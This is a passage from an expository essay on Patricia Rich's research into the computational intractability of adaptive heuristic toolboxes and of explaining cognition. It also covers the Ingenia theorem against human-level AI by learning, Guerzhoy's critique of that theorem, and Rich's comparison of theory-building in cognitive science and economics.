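This gives little support to classical minds. The formal problem measures the quality of a classical mind's choices but not its speed, so the mind could count as successful even if the animal starved before it finished calculating. Rich and colleagues also say that classical minds might have been impossible to evolve for other reasons. Their main conclusion is that the three rival theories move the difficulty from the mind to evolution without removing it. They write that, if they had to bet, they would bet that evolution did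 only part of the work and left minds able to put together their own ways of choosing. They also suggest that the world may be "friendly", meaning that the problems it presents tend to be solvable. They admit that this is speculation and not yet an explanation.

### Luck, success and the worst case

The response that evolution is random rather than algorithmic, and that humans were perhaps just lucky, is weaker than it seems. Complexity theorists widely believe that ordinary methods can quickly solve any problem that randomised methods can solve quickly. If so, no random process can reliably find good toolboxes in a reasonable time either.

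Evolution could have produced a good toolbox by a single stroke of luck, but Rich and colleagues argue that this would be a poor explanation. If a coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, we look for something that made tails likely rather than conclude that the coin was fair and the thrower lucky. Likewise, an explanation by adaptation has to describe a process that *tends* to produce good toolboxes. The third theorem also implies that one lucky find would not be enough, because each change in the environment could require another.

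Defenders of heuristics can also point to their successes. Dogs and people catch flying objects by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, with no need to calculate a trajectory. Defenders can argue that some process must have produced such good heuristics, whatever the theorems imply. Rich and colleagues answer that these examples cover a small part of what people do and may not be typical, since researchers choose both the task and the environment. A researcher who studies contests that famous players usually win, for example, will find that betting on the famous player works well. Such findings show that some heuristics work well in some environments, but not that evolution or learning would tend to discover these pairings.

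The reply is convincing against the claim that heuristics explain human thinking in general, but it doesn't affect the individual examples. Rich and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show the toolbox theory is false. They call it "crucially incomplete" because it doesn't explain how the toolbox came about. They also don't consider it worse off than its rivals. Theories on which people reason by updating probabilities face intractability problems too, so the toolbox theory has only lost its apparent advantage.

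The most serious objection is that the hard cases might never occur in the particular world where humans evolved. NP-hardness means that no fast method works for *every* environment. The philosopher Richard Samuels has noted that cognitive scientists expect almost any interesting problem to be intractable in the worst case, so finding one more such problem reveals little. The same objection is also relevant to the later AI-by-Learning proof.

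This point has some merit. For instance, the low minimum scores in the first theorem are less damaging than they sound. If there are ten actions and at least one is satisfactory in every situation, always taking the action that is satisfactory most often gives a score of at least 10 per cent. A minimum below 10 per cent is hard to reach only where there are more than ten actions or where some situations have no satisfactory action.

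Rich and colleagues agree that unusual environments may cause the intractability. But they think toolbox theorists should then identify which features of the real world make adaptation feasible, and prove that they do. A theory that included those features would be stronger, and complexity theory provides the tools for finding them.

Sweers had already made a start on this. Adaptation stays intractable, in the sense that matters here, if one limits only the toolbox, even by restricting the number of heuristics, their length and the score they must reach. It becomes tractable if the environment has few separate pieces of information and few actions, or few satisfactory actions in each situation.

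Much of the information in the real world is correlated. Suppose there are 100 true-or-false facts that fall into five groups, and the facts in each group are always true or false together. Then there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible situations instead of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). Sweers considered this the most promising way around the problem, but noted that real correlations are rarely perfect and left open whether imperfect ones would be enough. Her proof also relies on trying every possible toolbox, which is practical only when the numbers are very small.

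Toolbox theorists could also appeal to learning. They already hold that people assemble heuristics from evolved capacities such as recognition memory and imitation, and the psychologists Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto have proposed that people learn from rewards which heuristic to use. In 2015, Otworowska and colleagues thought that learning might succeed where evolution alone failed, because a learner can build a model of the environment and use it to guide the search. But such a learner would have to use a lot of information, which fits poorly with a theory that explains good decisions by simple and frugal methods. The later theorems apply to learning too, so a learner would also need an environment with the right structure.

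*More Thumbs Than Rules* (2022) also questions the evolutionary account. Some simple heuristics predict heart attacks about as well as slow and complex medical procedures do. On a strict evolutionary account, these heuristics would have to be gradual refinements of older ones. The paper explores an alternative called exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose, or for none, is put to a new use. This would explain how people can have useful heuristics that natural selection didn't shape for their current use. But old heuristics would still have to be matched to new tasks, a problem that Rich and colleagues proved to be intractable in general.

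## The limits of explaining minds and of building human-level AI

### A scientist with perfect data

Cognitive scientists also have to search a huge space of possible minds to explain the behaviour they observe. After many published findings in psychology failed to hold up in repeat experiments, reformers concentrated on getting more reliable data. Rich was first author of *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), in which she, de Haan, van Rooij and the computer scientist Todd Wareham asked how much difficulty would remain if the data were perfect.

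They imagine a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has error-free records of how someone behaved in various situations and wants a description that fits them. Dr. Conjectura can describe a function, which gives the person's response to each situation, or an algorithm, which also gives the steps that lead to it. For example, the function might be that a diner accepts any dish worth at least a certain minimum to them. Dr. Conjectura must then find a value for each dish and a minimum that together fit all the recorded choices. An algorithm might add that the diner reads the menu from the top and stops at the first dish that is good enough.

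An explanation has to fit into an article or a book, so Rich and colleagues consider a maximum length, *K*. They proved four theorems about functions and four matching ones about algorithms:

| | No limit on length | Length at most *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Can some method always find a description that fits, or establish that there is none? | No | Yes |
| Can it do so in polynomial time? | No | No |
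| Can one quickly check a proposed description? | No | Yes |

If descriptions have a length limit, there are finitely many of them, so Dr. Conjectura could in principle try them all. Without a limit, the search might never end, and for some explanatory languages no other method always works either. But even a limit does not make the task feasible, because there are about 10⁴²⁴⁵ ways to fill a page with 3,000 letters and, if P ≠ NP, no fast method works in every case.

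All this holds even if the mind only does tractable things. Accepting explanations that fit only half the data doesn't help. Assuming a particular kind of mind in advance, such as one with an adaptive toolbox, doesn't help much either, because the task stays intractable even for systems with few internal states and simple rules.

Rich and colleagues conclude that scientists should not try to replace their judgement with a fixed procedure, and that the field should allow an unlimited variety of approaches. The paper's better reason for variety is that people who follow one procedure can get stuck in a small part of the possibilities while believing that they are searching all of them. The number of researchers is not a sufficient reason by itself, because if a search takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a million researchers who share it equally still need about 10²⁴ steps each.

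### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) applied nearly the same problem to AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. A preprint was public by August 2023, when the web developer Bjarnason (2023) quoted its conclusion in his online notes. The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the paper online on 27 September 2024.

Rich's position as the last of the six authors probably means little. Some fields reserve last place for the senior researcher, but here the final four names are in alphabetical order and van Rooij is the corresponding author. It is unclear which parts of the paper are Rich's work.

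The paper's target is the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce human-level AI, and soon. Its authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. The data on human behaviour contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia can have as many samples as they want and use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is certain to exist. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of length at most *K* that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance. *K* now stands for the available computer memory, not the length of a publication. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

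Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *A*(*s*) is the program's response, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. If 2 of 100 behaviours are acceptable, a program that picks at random succeeds with probability 0.02.

The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat chance, where *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n*², the program must score 0.03 when *n* is 10 and 0.0201 when *n* is 100. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

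Dr. Ingenia's program can be wrong in almost every situation, whereas Dr. Conjectura's description has to fit the data. But the program must also work in situations outside the data.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each of which pairs a string of *n* binary digits with an answer, 0 or 1. They also promise that either some fast program of length at most *k* always gives the right answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to tell which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different.

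Suppose, then, that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it as follows:

1. Treat each string as a situation and 0 and 1 as the only two behaviours, so that chance is 0.5.
2. Run the learning method many times on the examples.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

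Suppose the method works in one run out of ten, and a program counts as a success if it is right 51 per cent of the time. If a perfect program exists, 50 runs have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If no program beats guessing, none of the 50 runs will produce a success. Testing on 100,000 fresh examples is more than enough to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from 50.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable and call this the Ingenia theorem. Because the procedure relies on random samples, the conclusion also requires that randomised methods cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly.

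### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

In the reduction, the learning method has to cope with whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails for this reason. The proof rules out a method that can learn from *any* source of examples that a computer can generate quickly, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned in this way. An AI company only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, records of people playing chess reflect the rules of chess.

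Guerzhoy, who works at the University of Toronto, shows that the same argument would also lead to false conclusions. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition, the mathematics stays the same. Learning to label these photographs would then be intractable, yet neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. One could even "prove" that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. This repeats the worst-case objection to the toolbox proofs, with examples of learning problems that people have solved.

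There is also reason to think that human behaviour is not a hard case by the paper's own standard, since some behaviours are acceptable much more often than others. Suppose that, of the 100 behaviours in the earlier example, a polite nod is acceptable in 5 per cent of situations. A program that always nods then scores 0.05, well above the chance level of 0.02, and an engineer could find it by counting how often people nod. In the hard cases behind the proof, by contrast, 0 and 1 must be almost equally common, or a program that always gave the same answer would beat chance.

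Van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard to make their theorem stronger, and for arbitrary data it does. For human behaviour, however, the low standard makes the task easy, provided that some behaviours remain common as situations become more complex. The nodding program is nothing like a mind, and a higher standard would exclude it, but a proof would still have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard.

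Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. The paper does describe human cognition as able, in principle, to compute anything computable. But people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. If people mostly use known algorithms, the training data may already contain code for them. Instructions also seem relevant, since someone who follows an unfamiliar procedure usually has them. The instructions are part of the situation, so a program could succeed by learning to follow instructions instead of learning every procedure separately.

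The authors do not appear to have published a reply, though Guerzhoy cites a social media post in which van Rooij treats the theorem's restriction to data that a computer can generate quickly as significant. He answers that this condition still allows data produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input too thoroughly for anyone to learn the pattern. He adds that no one has shown human behaviour to be like this.

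Guerzhoy's criticism seems correct, but it does not show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he doesn't claim that it does. A successful proof would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data, as the ImageNet networks' assumptions suited photographs. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) similarly concludes that formal arguments in general remain far from proofs, usually because cognitive science is not yet developed enough or because a result about the worst case doesn't settle the average case.

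### From the theorem to real AI

Even for arbitrary data, the theorem only concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex. It doesn't give the amount needed at any particular level of complexity, so no one can use it to calculate how many years or computers a given system would need.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless argue that any real system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its general capacities, such as language or reasoning. They call such systems "at best decoys" and say they fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. In comments published by ScienceBlog, van Rooij said there would never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning.

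The paper's argument is stronger against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved this claim. However, van Rooij and colleagues demand that anyone who makes it have a fast procedure that provably finds human-level AI. That is a very high standard, since engineers often have good reason to expect success without a proof.

To support their claims about real systems, van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which AI seemed human-like until researchers tested it more strictly. They also cite a finding that abilities which appear to emerge as models grow often result from the researchers' choice of measure. These studies date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about later systems.

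No success by an AI system could refute the Ingenia theorem, which is compatible with any achievement at a fixed level of complexity. The practical conclusion, however, is a prediction about real systems, so their performance can be evidence against it. The paper treats "human-like" and "human-level" together, but an AI system could match or surpass people at difficult reasoning without behaving as they do. A test that exposes unhuman behaviour therefore does not establish how capable the system is.

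Poor results on a test also would not show that the underlying problem is intractable, because people often fail at a task for years before they find a method that works.

### What theory is for

Van Rooij and colleagues have another objection to AI as a route to understanding the mind, which depends less on the theorem. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that building a mind would be enough to explain it. Many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a list can be sorted in many ways, and no one can tell from the sorted list which was used. A machine that behaved just like a person might therefore work quite differently inside. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend using ideas from computer science to make theories precise and to test whether a brain could carry out what the theories require, as Rich's work on toolboxes does.

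Rich shares responsibility for these claims as a co-author but does not appear to have published anything alone about AI or its risks. In January 2026 the University of Bayreuth repository listed three papers by Rich, all written alone, and none had AI in its title. Van Rooij and Guest continue the argument without Rich in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they warn that psychology's weak theories combine badly with the tendency in AI to mistake its products for minds. Radboud University's news item on the paper illustrates the point with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them.

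Rich's own view of theory is clearest in *The Whys and Hows of Theory* (Rich, 2024), a paper from the same issue of *Computational Brain & Behavior*. It arose from a 2022 workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands, "What Makes a Good Theory?", which led to a special issue. The paper compares cognitive science with economics. Both study complex systems that are also open, meaning there is no limit to the outside factors that could matter.

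Economists handle this with simple formal models. Someone who studies the ice cream market might start with the weather and the cost of ingredients and ignore the seller's hairstyle. The next model might add the trend away from animal products. Each model leaves out nearly everything, but over time economists build many related models and learn which conclusions still hold when the assumptions change. Rich argues that this takes patience, and that early models can look less valuable than they are. If researchers had abandoned game theory because its first models were primitive, evolutionary biology would not exist as we know it.

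This defence of dividing a problem into parts is compatible with the 2024 paper on AI, which argues that engineers cannot get around the Ingenia theorem by building a mind piece by piece. If making the pieces and putting them together were both tractable, making the whole mind would be too. But Rich's economists never have to assemble their models into a complete economy, because they use each one to understand some part of the real system.

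Rich also thinks theory partly protects economics from findings that fail to replicate. A hypothesis with no theoretical support is more likely to be false, so a positive result for it is more likely to be a fluke. There is little direct evidence for this protection. Rich cites a comparison in which economics experiments replicated better than those in two of three psychology projects, but the projects used different methods and economists rarely attempt replications. Economic experiments also tend to stay close to the models they test, so a successful replication may reveal little about behaviour in other settings.

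Rich doesn't want cognitive science to become like economics in every respect. Mainstream economists share a single style of modelling and often know nothing about what colleagues outside the mainstream are doing, even when those colleagues have methods that could help them. Cognitive science has the variety that economics lacks, and Rich wants it to protect both that variety and the slow theoretical work that experimental psychology tends to crowd out.
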